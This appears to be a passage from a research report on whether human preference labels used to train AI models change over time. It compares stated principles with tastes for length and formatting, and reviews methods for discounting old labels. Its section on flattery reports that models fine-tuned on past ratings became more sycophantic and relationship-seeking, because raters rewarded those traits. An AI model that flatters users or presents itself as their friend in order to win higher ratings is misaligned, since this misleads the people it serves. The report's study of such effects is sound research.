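People's stated priorities can also stay the same while their particular tastes change. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the team that studied Arena's votes, found a related gap in the original PRISM data between the priorities that 1,396 participants stated and the ratings they later gave. Before the 2023 participants rated any answers, they had scored how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on.

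People who cared more than others about a quality gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. But the qualities a person ranked highest did not predict how much that person rewarded length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight in later ones.

The 92% figure is therefore fair evidence that people's general aims for AI lasted, but weak evidence about their tastes in length or layout. Someone could endorse "be clear and honest" in both years but like long answers in the first and find them tiresome in the second.

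### Has the taste for long answers faded?

In 2023, PRISM participants preferred longer answers. Between two answers to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This was the strongest association among the 12 features that Chen and colleagues measured in their PRISM study. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

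People differed in how much they liked length. Relative to the spread of each person's ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate longer answers lower.

These differences were stable across a person's conversations, but a developer could not easily have identified who held which taste. When the researchers split each person's conversations at random and estimated the weights separately in each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across features. Simulations showed that even real differences would produce such a low correlation with so little data, because a typical participant had only six conversations. The stability was also measured only within one study in late 2023, so we can't infer whether anyone kept the same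 taste for two years.

Kirk and colleagues' follow-up provides some evidence on that. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also learned something about each individual. In 2025 the returning participants, without knowing which model was which, compared both versions with the original model and with a model whose instructions described the participant.

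| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personalised | 31.8% | about 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | about 355 characters |
| Original | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Instructions describing the participant | 17.7% | 262 characters |

So two-year-old ratings still helped to produce answers that people preferred. Much of the benefit came from length, however. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. The fine-tuned models wrote about 49 characters more than the original, which gives:

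1.57^0.49 ≈ 1.25

The pooled model's odds of being chosen were 1.31 times the original's, but length could account for most of that advantage. The personalised model's odds were 1.46 times the original's, and its advantage remained significant after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

After two years, people who had become much more experienced with AI still preferred longer answers. This goes against the assumption that tastes in style are short-lived, but it doesn't establish that the preference was as strong as before. The experiment also had no model trained on fresh ratings, so it can't show how much value the old ratings had lost. All of these answers were only a few sentences long, so the extra length may have added useful content.

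Chatbot Arena's coefficient for length barely changed between August 2024 and April 2025, which suggests that voters' taste for length didn't change dramatically in those eight months. The comparison is rough, though, because the two fits used different votes, models and features, and a standard deviation of length may not be the same number of words in both.

Researchers could make a cleaner comparison with data they already have. Arena's log contains no text, but it records the length of every answer. Chen and colleagues used the lengths to check for changes in the models and to adjust their estimates. After the adjustment, "both are bad" still rose by 1.59 points a month. Researchers could also use the lengths to estimate, month by month, how much length helped an answer win when the same two fixed models were compared. PRISM and its follow-up could support a similar comparison because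 the same 530 people judged answers in both years, though the models and the way people gave their verdicts differed.

Changes in taste for emoji and formatting are harder to track. Chatbot Arena's 2024 fit had no term for emoji, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 2025 one. Company data may not help either. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models for the AI characters on its social apps. Meta filtered its comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't rely on superficial features. This is sensible for training, but it removes evidence of whether annotators' tastes in emoji and length were changing.

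### Flattery still earns higher ratings

The returning PRISM participants also rewarded some behaviour that a developer might not want to preserve. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences.

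| Trait | Increase after fine-tuning | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | 0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 |

The figures in the last column control for the other traits and the length of the replies. Multiplying across each row suggests that extra specificity added about 2.2 points to ratings on the 100-point scale, extra sycophancy about 1.1 and extra relationship-seeking about 0.7.

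Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters showed no such liking for flattery, but they were reading flattery addressed to someone else, whereas the PRISM participants were talking about their own values and feelings. An AI judge could also score ordinary kindness as sycophancy.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure how much people rewarded sycophancy in 2023, so we can't tell whether this preference grew or shrank. But models trained on the 2023 ratings became more sycophantic, and the same people still rated sycophantic replies higher in 2025, so favouring newer labels would not have removed the preference.

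### Changes that don't follow the calendar

A person's preferences may stay the same for months and then shift after a new job or a move. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice such shifts. In one example, an imaginary user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. She tells the assistant about the job but never mentions the new preference. The best of 25 models picked the answer that suited the user's current preferences 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. When a preference had changed, the models' wrong answers favoured the old one. Two newer models did 11 and 22 points better when the user stated the change.

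To make the imaginary users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys, the participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named a new experience they had planned, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those before and after the experience.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences, and with a threshold of two points, 45.7% did. Some of this movement may have nothing to do with the event, since people often answer the same question differently on different days, a problem that also affects studies of moral judgement. The estimate left out planned events that were delayed or fell through, which could have shown how much ratings move without the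 event.

Of the 52 preferences, 24 are concrete, such as those about spicy food, crowds and exercise, and 28 are what Li and colleagues call value-based. Comparing the two groups could help test whether tastes change faster than principles. The paper suggests comparing them but doesn't report the comparison. Any result would need careful interpretation, because the value-based group includes a liking for competition and for taking risks, which are closer to personality than to principle. Only a few items, such as helping others at personal cost, resemble principles.

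The questions were also about daily life, not AI answers. A person who develops a taste for crowded restaurants may still want the same kind of answer from an AI. However, 87% of the participants reported working in data annotation or AI training, so people who do the kind of work that produces preference labels can report large changes in their own preferences within two weeks.

If preferences change mainly in response to events, a label's age is a poor guide to whether it is still accurate. Most events in the study changed preferences little, so discounting every label after a fixed time would reduce the weight of many that were still accurate. It would also be too slow to discount outdated labels from someone whose preferences had just changed.

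Changes in how developers collect labels also make old and new labels harder to compare. Meta went through 15 versions of its character model between January 2024 and September 2025, and Nie and colleagues report that annotators judged conversations with successive versions. Meta also changed the questions annotators answered in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures it wanted to fix. It kept two questions throughout: whether the model had refused a request it should have accepted, and whether it was repeating a stock phrase.

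If a reward model trained on the first year of such labels predicted the second year's poorly, annotators' tastes might have changed. Annotators might equally have been answering different questions about different conversations, with a model that no longer made the old mistakes. To separate these causes, a developer would need to have annotators judge some of the first year's answers again under the first year's instructions.

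## Are judgements about harm and fairness steadier than tastes?

Psychologists have often asked the same person the same moral question twice, much as a developer would have to ask annotators to judge old answers again. If principles deserve protection from fading because they last, people should repeat their moral judgements reliably, and more reliably than their judgements of taste. There is much more evidence on how reliably people repeat moral judgements than on how that compares with taste.

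### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life to gain, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The task resembles preference labelling because people see two options and pick one without giving a reason.

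Each session had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and finished at least three of the five sessions. The results cover only those 404.

Response stability is the share of showings in which a person gave their more usual answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times has a response stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. This measure makes people look steadier than they are. A person who tossed a coin ten times would score about 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. And if someone has an 80% chance of picking A each time, any two of their labels will conflict fairly often:

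0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly split.

Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, which concerns how a person weighs the features. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from one session, fitted another to a different session, and had both predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs. The measure, like Cohen's kappa, is agreement beyond chance. If Monday's model and Thursday's model agree on 85% of pairs, and chance alone would produce 50%, then:

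model stability = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The two measures can disagree. Someone indifferent between two patients may pick differently each time while still weighing the features the same way. Someone else may switch from favouring the longest wait to favouring the greatest gain in life, yet give the same answer to a repeated pair because one patient is ahead on both. But the measures usually agreed. When the researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, 147 people were steady on both, 153 unsteady on both, and 104 steady on only one.

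The models for two sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Noise should be as large after two days as after ten, so a few people may have changed how they decided. People with steady answers tended to rely increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought or been getting tired, and their choices alone don't show which.

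Unsteady people were harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small networks for every group. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 20% of the time.

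### Clear cases and close calls

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had already tried a similar design on a smaller scale in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three hard.

On the easy pairs, almost all participants agreed with one another, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the hard pairs, they did so 86–88% of the time. In one hard pair, patient A had waited longer and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain twice as many years of life. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

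People were more likely to switch when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over ones that matched it. They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

This suggests that the principles were steadier than the verdicts. Someone can firmly believe that a long wait matters and that extra years of life matter, and still waver when the two conflict. The bleach question is an easy case by this standard, and we expect people who know which answer is dangerous to reject it every time. How many warnings to put in an answer about medication is a closer call. A developer can't simply drop the close calls, though, because they reveal the most about how a person weighs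 one consideration against another.

Boerstler and colleagues also checked how much model instability comes from the fitting itself. They invented a decision-maker that always followed the same rule and fitted a separate model to each session of its answers.

| Models compared (larger study) | Share of predictions that matched |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of the invented, perfectly consistent decision-maker | 88.6% |
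| Different sessions of the same real person | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |

The models of real people disagreed on about 20% of predictions, while models of someone whose preferences never change disagreed on about 11%. More than half of the apparent instability could therefore be fitting error. The later study also fitted its models to 60 answers at a time, so its stability scores probably contain similar errors.

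The 6-point gap between the last two rows understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the researchers used each person's answers from all sessions for the comparison between people, which gave them better-fitting models.

People also change their answers to moral questions other than kidney allocation. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas about whether to sacrifice some people to save others, 8–20% of participants switched sides. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared such dilemmas with two standard questionnaires about morality and found that people's answers to all three were about equally stable.

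### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Some people who change their answers may have had no view to begin with. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers at one time poorly predicted their answers at another. The term non-attitude comes from this line of research. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI training data and distinguishes non-attitudes from three other kinds of response. Its examples come from PRISM, where some people rated the same exchange with the same model more than once on a 100-point scale.

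| Kind of response | Example | Ratings by one person | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no view at all | The model returns a greeting | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | The model stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: a failure of the task | The model only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
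| Genuine preference, though still unsettled | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

They propose a different check for each problem:

- To find non-attitudes, show the same item again later.
- To find constructed preferences, ask the same thing in different words.
- To find people who are answering carelessly, reverse the order of the two answers.
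- To find out whether someone has a coherent position, compare their ratings of several items that involve the same value.

None of these checks would detect that two people interpret the question differently if each does so consistently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will look stable. Interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters might reveal the difference.

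Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine preference. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers chose the cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, which helps explain why they classified all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and thanks as non-attitudes.

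Judgements of harm varied too. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request in different words. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher on average, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. Some may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not.

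### Would removing inconsistent raters help?

The most striking result in the paper is that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. However, this result doesn't use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a group:

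inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the group / variance expected if the same number of prompts came at random from all the person's ratings

A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings within a group vary as much as their ratings in general. But prompts within a group can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from a mild question to a request for graphic abuse. A rater who gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 counts as less consistent on this measure than one who gives all five 90, even though only the first rater is making careful distinctions.

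This may also explain why raters with low ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average. If someone rates everything in a group near the top of the scale, their ratings have little room to vary. The flipped verdicts therefore show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that the remaining raters had more genuine preferences.

Some verdicts would also flip with almost any change of raters. The researchers simulated panels of five people drawn from only half the raters and compared them with panels drawn from everyone. Using the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

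Repeating actual questions would be a better test. By their estimate, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would cost only another $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats for each annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two showings so that people don't just remember their first answer. A developer could then measure response stability separately for comparisons that depend on layout and those that depend on safety.

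### Moral attitudes last slightly longer

The studies so far show that moral judgements waver, but not whether they waver more or less than other judgements. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) comes closer to answering that. In five studies, 1,395 people reported their attitudes on some of 19 topics, from same-sex marriage to fast food, and did so again between two days and two months later. In the first survey, they also rated how much they based each attitude on their moral beliefs.

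Attitudes were more stable when people saw them as more strongly based on morals. The slope linking first and second answers was 0.85 for attitudes one standard deviation above average on this measure, and 0.73 for those one standard deviation below. If two such people both started 20 points more favourable than average towards something, we'd expect the one with the more strongly moral view to be about 17 points above average in the second survey, and the other about 15.

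That difference is small, and attitudes with little moral basis were also fairly stable. The pattern was clear for Donald Trump and same-sex marriage but reversed for coffee, where people who saw less of a moral basis for their attitude had more stable attitudes.

The effect depended on whether the individual saw the attitude as moral, and it was no larger for topics that people in general treated as moral. A developer who classified every label about safety as a "principle" would therefore not necessarily pick out the steadiest judgements.

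Research on social media points the other way. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of work on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines reports that people who used moral language were more likely to change their position over time. The exceptions were views expressed in terms of care for others or loyalty to a group, which were more stable. Language about fairness went with less stable views. That would suggest judgements about harm are steadier than judgements about fairness, but people can use moral language in a tweet without seeing their attitude as moral in the sense that Luttrell and Togans measured. The facts about the vaccines and the pandemic were also changing.

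### Noise, changes of mind and changes in the population

A person who gives different answers on two occasions may be wavering around one view or may have adopted a new one. Response stability is a poor way to tell these cases apart because it ignores the order of the answers.

| What happened | Ten answers to the same pair | Response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a settled view | A A B A A A A B A A | 80% |
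| One lasting change of mind | A A A A A B B B B B | 50% |

The person who changed their mind once, possibly after careful thought, gets the lowest score the measure allows. The order of the answers shows that the change lasted, but a developer would have to ask for the person's reasons to find out whether they had thought it through.

A population's average can also move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40% of annotators approve of some kind of answer. A quarter of all the annotators then leave, and 80% of their replacements approve. The overall share rises to 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%. In the study of Arena's votes, by contrast, returning voters had become harsher, and newcomers were harsher too.

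It's hard to tell noise from lasting change with only two surveys, as in Luttrell and Togans's research, and a third helps. Suppose someone rates a statement 7 out of 10 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If they have changed their mind, the best guess for the third survey is about 4. If they have a settled view and their answers are noisy, the first answer is as informative as the second, so the best guess is between them.

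In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared these two accounts using 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that re-interviewed the same people between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted the settled views account somewhat better than the active updating one. If that is right, much of the change in people's answers is temporary, and slow changes in public opinion may come in large part from younger people replacing older ones.

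This conclusion may depend on how long researchers follow people. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that the evidence for settled views comes from short panels, and points to longer studies that found changes after major life transitions. Its analysis uses six long-running panels and allows for both early imprinting and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the disagreement arises because researchers have asked whether people change, when they should ask how much.

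| Research | Time between answers | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Within one round of rating | Noise and effects of wording |
| Keswani and colleagues; Boerstler and colleagues | Minutes to about two weeks | Noise and quick shifts in how people decide |
| Luttrell and Togans | Two days to two months | Noise and change of mind mixed together |
| Kiley and Vaisey | Several years | Lasting change as against noise |
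| *Change in personal culture over the life course* | Longer still | Change at different stages of life |

The kidney studies are therefore weak evidence about whether principles fade over years. They mostly measure noise, which is no reason to give older labels less weight. If each of an annotator's labels has an 80% chance of matching their settled view, the majority of five labels will match it 94% of the time, however old some of them are, while the latest label alone will match it only 80% of the time. Favouring recent labels makes sense only if the person, or the population, has changed.

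### Taste and principle in the same people

To compare fairly how steady tastes and principles are, researchers would need to ask the same people about both, on the same scale and after the same delay. The second of Luttrell and Togans's five studies comes closest to this: 148 students rated coffee, football, fast food, Barack Obama and Muslims from "very bad" to "very good" twice, about three weeks apart. Attitudes with a stronger moral basis were again a little more stable, with a slope of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for those with a weaker one.

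The list includes some plain matters of taste and at least one attitude that many people would call moral. But the students rated people and things rather than choosing between answers. A liking for coffee may also last much longer than a liking for bullet points, because coffee stays the same while AI models and the answers they produce keep changing.

The *HorizonBench* surveys could also support such a comparison, but Li and colleagues didn't report one. None of these researchers had the same people judge the same AI answers twice for both layout and harm.

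## How could the style part be made to fade while the rest is kept?

*Right Now, Wrong Then* lets old preferences fade in the simplest way, by giving older labels less weight in training.

### Discounting the whole label

The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which an answer's score depends on how much likelier the assistant has become to write it during training:

score = τ × log(probability under the trained assistant / probability under the starting model)

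The constant τ sets the scale. Each label carries the same penalty as in a reward model, and the new method multiplies it by a discount:

loss = sum over all labels of γ^k × (−log P(chosen answer wins))

Here k is the label's age, counted in time steps from the newest labels, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

If a step is one month and γ is 0.95, a label's weight halves every ln(0.5) / ln(0.95), or about 13.5, months. A two-year-old label keeps 0.95^24, or 29%, of its weight. Small changes in γ have a large effect over several years.

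| γ per month | Half-life | Weight after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 months | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 months | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |

*Right Now, Wrong Then* also uses 0.95 in some experiments, but applies it per step in a dataset of 100 steps. If those steps covered five years, each would last 18 days and the half-life would be about 8 months.

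The researchers simulated the drift. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, they assigned each of 10,000 pairs of answers to a random time step. One reward model picked the better answer in pairs before a certain step, and a different reward model picked it in the rest. The test used 500 new pairs labelled by the second reward model. When the two reward models disagreed on most of the training pairs and the switch came late, the discounted method predicted the test labels up to 20 percentage points more accurately than the undiscounted methods.

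If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels are new, but discounting older labels with γ at 0.95 gives the new ones 65% of the total weight. Ordinary DPO, which has no discount, mostly learns the old preferences because they are in the majority.

In two other experiments, preferences drifted gradually. In one, they shifted from American answers to survey questions towards German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for the undiscounted methods. In the other, the labels shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the discounted method did more than 10 points better. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, barely helped. Discounting did no harm when there was no drift.

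These experiments show that the method can recover recent preferences from a mixed dataset, but not how fast real preferences change or whether old labels contain anything worth keeping, because the test counted only the new labels as right. In the safety experiment, the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. If the labels had switched from safety to helpfulness instead, the same method would have discounted the safety labels.

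The paper's theory has the same limitation. It recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where B is the total amount that the model's ideal parameters move, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of steps. B adds up all the movement, so the formula gives the same discount whether the change is in people's taste for bullets or in their standards for truth.

### Real drift in film ratings

Discounting did worse on a large set of real ratings. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films over six years. Koren tested many rates of exponential decay on later ratings from the same customers. Predictions improved as the decay became weaker, and were best with no decay.

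Customers' tastes changed during those years, but many of their old preferences persisted, and even an outdated rating helped show which films appealed to the same people. Each customer had rated too few films for the model to do without that information.

Koren instead kept every rating at full weight and split the model's parameters. For example, a film's popularity had a steady part and a part that could differ in each period of about ten weeks:

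popularity in period t = steady part + adjustment for period t

Customers' generosity in rating and their tastes also had steady and changing parts. Accounting for change over time lowered the largest model's typical error from 0.891 to 0.880 stars on the 1-to-5-star scale. That drop is small, but a time-aware model with 10 taste factors was more accurate than a basic model with 200.

Much of the change was temporary. In a simpler model that ignored individual taste, about two-thirds of the improvement came from letting how generously each customer rated films vary from day to day. Someone in a bad mood may rate every film harshly, and a developer who treated this as a lasting change in taste would mispredict that person's ratings the next day.

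Unlike preference labels, film ratings contain hardly any judgements about truth or harm. Still, Koren's result is a good reason not to assume that discounting older data helps whenever preferences drift.

### Giving style its own coefficient

Discounting a label discounts every reason behind it, including a preference for truth, but the reward model can still learn that preference if fresh labels show it too. The loss is greatest for rare subjects, which get few fresh labels. Suppose a developer has 400 two-year-old comparisons about poisonous mixtures and only 10 new ones. If a label's weight is multiplied by 0.95 each month, all 410 together count for about 127 full labels, while thousands of recent comparisons about ordinary questions keep their full weight.

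The developer has to divide the model's parameters, as Koren did, so that only the style part fades. The two-coefficient model below and its derivations are original to this report. They use standard regression algebra and have not been tested on preference data.

Let x be how much more correct answer A is than answer B, and let z be how much longer and more heavily formatted it is, both in standard deviations. Then, in period t:

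log-odds that A wins = a × x + b_t × z

The coefficient *a* is the same in every period, while *b* has a separate value for each. Every label, old or new, counts at full weight toward the estimate of *a*, but only labels from 2026 count toward the estimate of *b* for 2026.

Suppose *a* stays at 1.5 while *b* falls from 1.0 in 2024 to 0.2 in 2026. The table shows the chance that A wins when the answers differ by one standard deviation.

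| Pair | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A is more correct, and the style is equal | 82% | 82% |
| A has more length and formatting, and both are equally correct | 73% | 55% |
| A is more correct, but B has more length and formatting | 62% | 79% |

The developer would use *a* and the latest *b* to score new answers. The latest *b* measures current taste, which may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same, whereas a developer who makes *b* decay is assuming that the taste is disappearing. If the developer had no recent labels and multiplied *b* by 0.95 each month, it would fall from 1.0 to 0.29 in two years. That would be a mistake if people still liked long answers as much as before, as Kirk and colleagues' returning participants may have done.

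Statisticians can already estimate Bradley–Terry models that change over time. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates the changing strengths of competitors, such as sports teams, without assuming that the changes follow a particular curve. The two-coefficient model needs a version of this that lets some parameters change while keeping the others fixed.

DPO makes it harder to separate style from the rest. As *Moral Change or Noise?* notes, it stores preferences implicitly in the assistant's parameters, so the developer has no separate style coefficient to adjust. This helps explain why discounting whole labels is the natural choice for DPO.

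### How an error in one coefficient gets into the other

The division works well if correctness and style are unrelated, but in real answers they often go together. Let ρ be the correlation between x and z.

Suppose the developer sets the style coefficient to b + e, where e is an error, and then fits *a* to the votes. The true log-odds are a × x + b × z. Once the developer subtracts the style part, this is left for *a* to explain:

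a × x − e × z

When x is 1, z is ρ on average. The fitted coefficient is therefore roughly:

fitted a = a − ρ × e

If the developer assumes that *b* has faded to 0.29 when it is still 1.0, e is −0.71. If the true *a* is 1.5, its fitted value depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between correctness and style (ρ) | Fitted *a* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.6 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 2.14 |

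At a correlation of 0.6, the model's coefficient for commitment to truth includes 0.43 points that come from people's taste for style. The developer has exempted that coefficient from fading, so those points will remain after the taste has passed.

Fitting both coefficients to the votes avoids this particular error, but estimating them equally precisely takes 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at a correlation of 0.6, and more than 5 times at 0.9.

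Errors in measuring correctness cause the opposite problem. A program can count words exactly, but even a careful fact-checker misses mistakes. Suppose 30% of the variation in the correctness scores is random error, and the correlation is again 0.6. The standard formula for errors in measurement lowers the fitted *a* from 1.5 to about 0.9. Length then acts as a clue to the correctness that the checker missed, so the style coefficient rises:

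fitted b = 1.0 + 0.6 × (1.5 − 0.9) = 1.36

More than a quarter of this "style" coefficient reflects a preference for truth, and that part would fade with the rest. This may be the more common error, since style is usually easier to measure than truth.

A developer who holds *a* constant also won't notice if it changes. If people become stricter about accuracy and the true *a* rises by 0.5, the estimate of *b* will rise by about 0.3 instead, and the developer would conclude that people's taste for long answers had grown stronger. To check for this, the developer can let both coefficients vary and see whether that predicts recent votes better.

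### Forgetting whatever turns out to be wrong

Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the features that should fade. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a system that picks one of several answers for a user, predicts the user's rating, and learns from the error in that prediction. It tracks how much evidence it has about each direction in its internal description of users and answers. After an unusually large error, it lowers its confidence in the direction where the error occurred and tries unfamiliar answers there more often, while keeping its confidence in the other directions.

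If only 5 of 128 directions have changed, uniform forgetting adds about 25 times as much uncertainty as selective forgetting to let the system relearn those five. This assumes the system was about equally sure of every direction.

The researchers tested the system on the PRISM ratings from 2023. After the initial training, they simulated drift by inverting the ratings of half the users, so a rating of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 became 0.2.

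| Method | Average rating of the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Same system without the forgetting step | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Using only recent data (best of three window sizes) | 0.560 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |

With no drift, selective forgetting scored 0.681, against 0.684 for always choosing the highest prediction, so it cost almost nothing.

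Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate the method with a user who starts to want more detail but still cares about accuracy. However, inverting all of a person's ratings doesn't simulate that user. Someone who had rewarded accurate answers would now reward inaccurate ones, and the system would learn to provide them. After the inversion, the system made some of its largest errors for users who had said they cared a lot about factuality. The method is a good way to track changing ratings with little computation, since its selection model runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But no part of it is protected from change, so if people stopped rewarding a principle, the system would lose it as readily as a taste.

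### Separate scores for separate criteria

Developers can also divide the score of a real reward model, which has billions of parameters rather than two coefficients. *ODIN* (2024) gives one reward model two outputs, a length score and a quality score, whose sum predicts people's choices. Training pushes the length score to correlate with the answer's length and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. A developer could then train an assistant on only the quality score. In principle, the developer could also refit the length score every year without changing the quality score.

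The extra output adds little computation to training, but the design shares the weakness of the two-coefficient model. If longer answers really are more likely to be correct, a quality score that is uncorrelated with length can't fully reward correctness. When correctness (x) and length (z) have a correlation of 0.6, the score can use only the part of correctness that length doesn't predict, x − 0.6z. An answer one standard deviation above average in correctness gets 1 point if its length is average, but only 0.4 if its length is also one standard deviation above average.

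*ODIN* also separates only length. *RRM* (2024) criticizes it for this and presents its own method as a way to remove several irrelevant features at once, including ones nobody has measured. A developer who wants style to fade gradually still has to measure it, because they can't give a new weight each year to a feature that training has removed.

Preferences can be divided more thoroughly by asking people to rate answers on each criterion separately and training a model to predict each rating. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which scores answers on criteria such as helpfulness and safety. A small network called the gating layer sets how much each criterion counts for a given prompt. Safety might count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem.

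Scoring each quality separately doesn't guarantee that the scores will be independent. Most of ArmoRM's scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so its designers subtracted a verbosity penalty from each one. Like style control, this also penalises answers whose extra length makes them better.

Separate ratings also take more work, because people have to answer several questions about each response. But they would let the developer collect new ratings for tone each year and keep the old ones for honesty. The gating layer, however, learns from ordinary choices between answers. If the developer retrains it on recent choices, the weight on safety can fall along with the weight on tone, even though the safety score hasn't changed.

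### Writing the principles down

Developers can also score some standards by written rules and keep preference labels for everything else. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. One reason was that safety labels become outdated when the company's guidelines change, and replacing them is slow and expensive.

The method breaks a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward for an answer is then:

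total reward = ordinary reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

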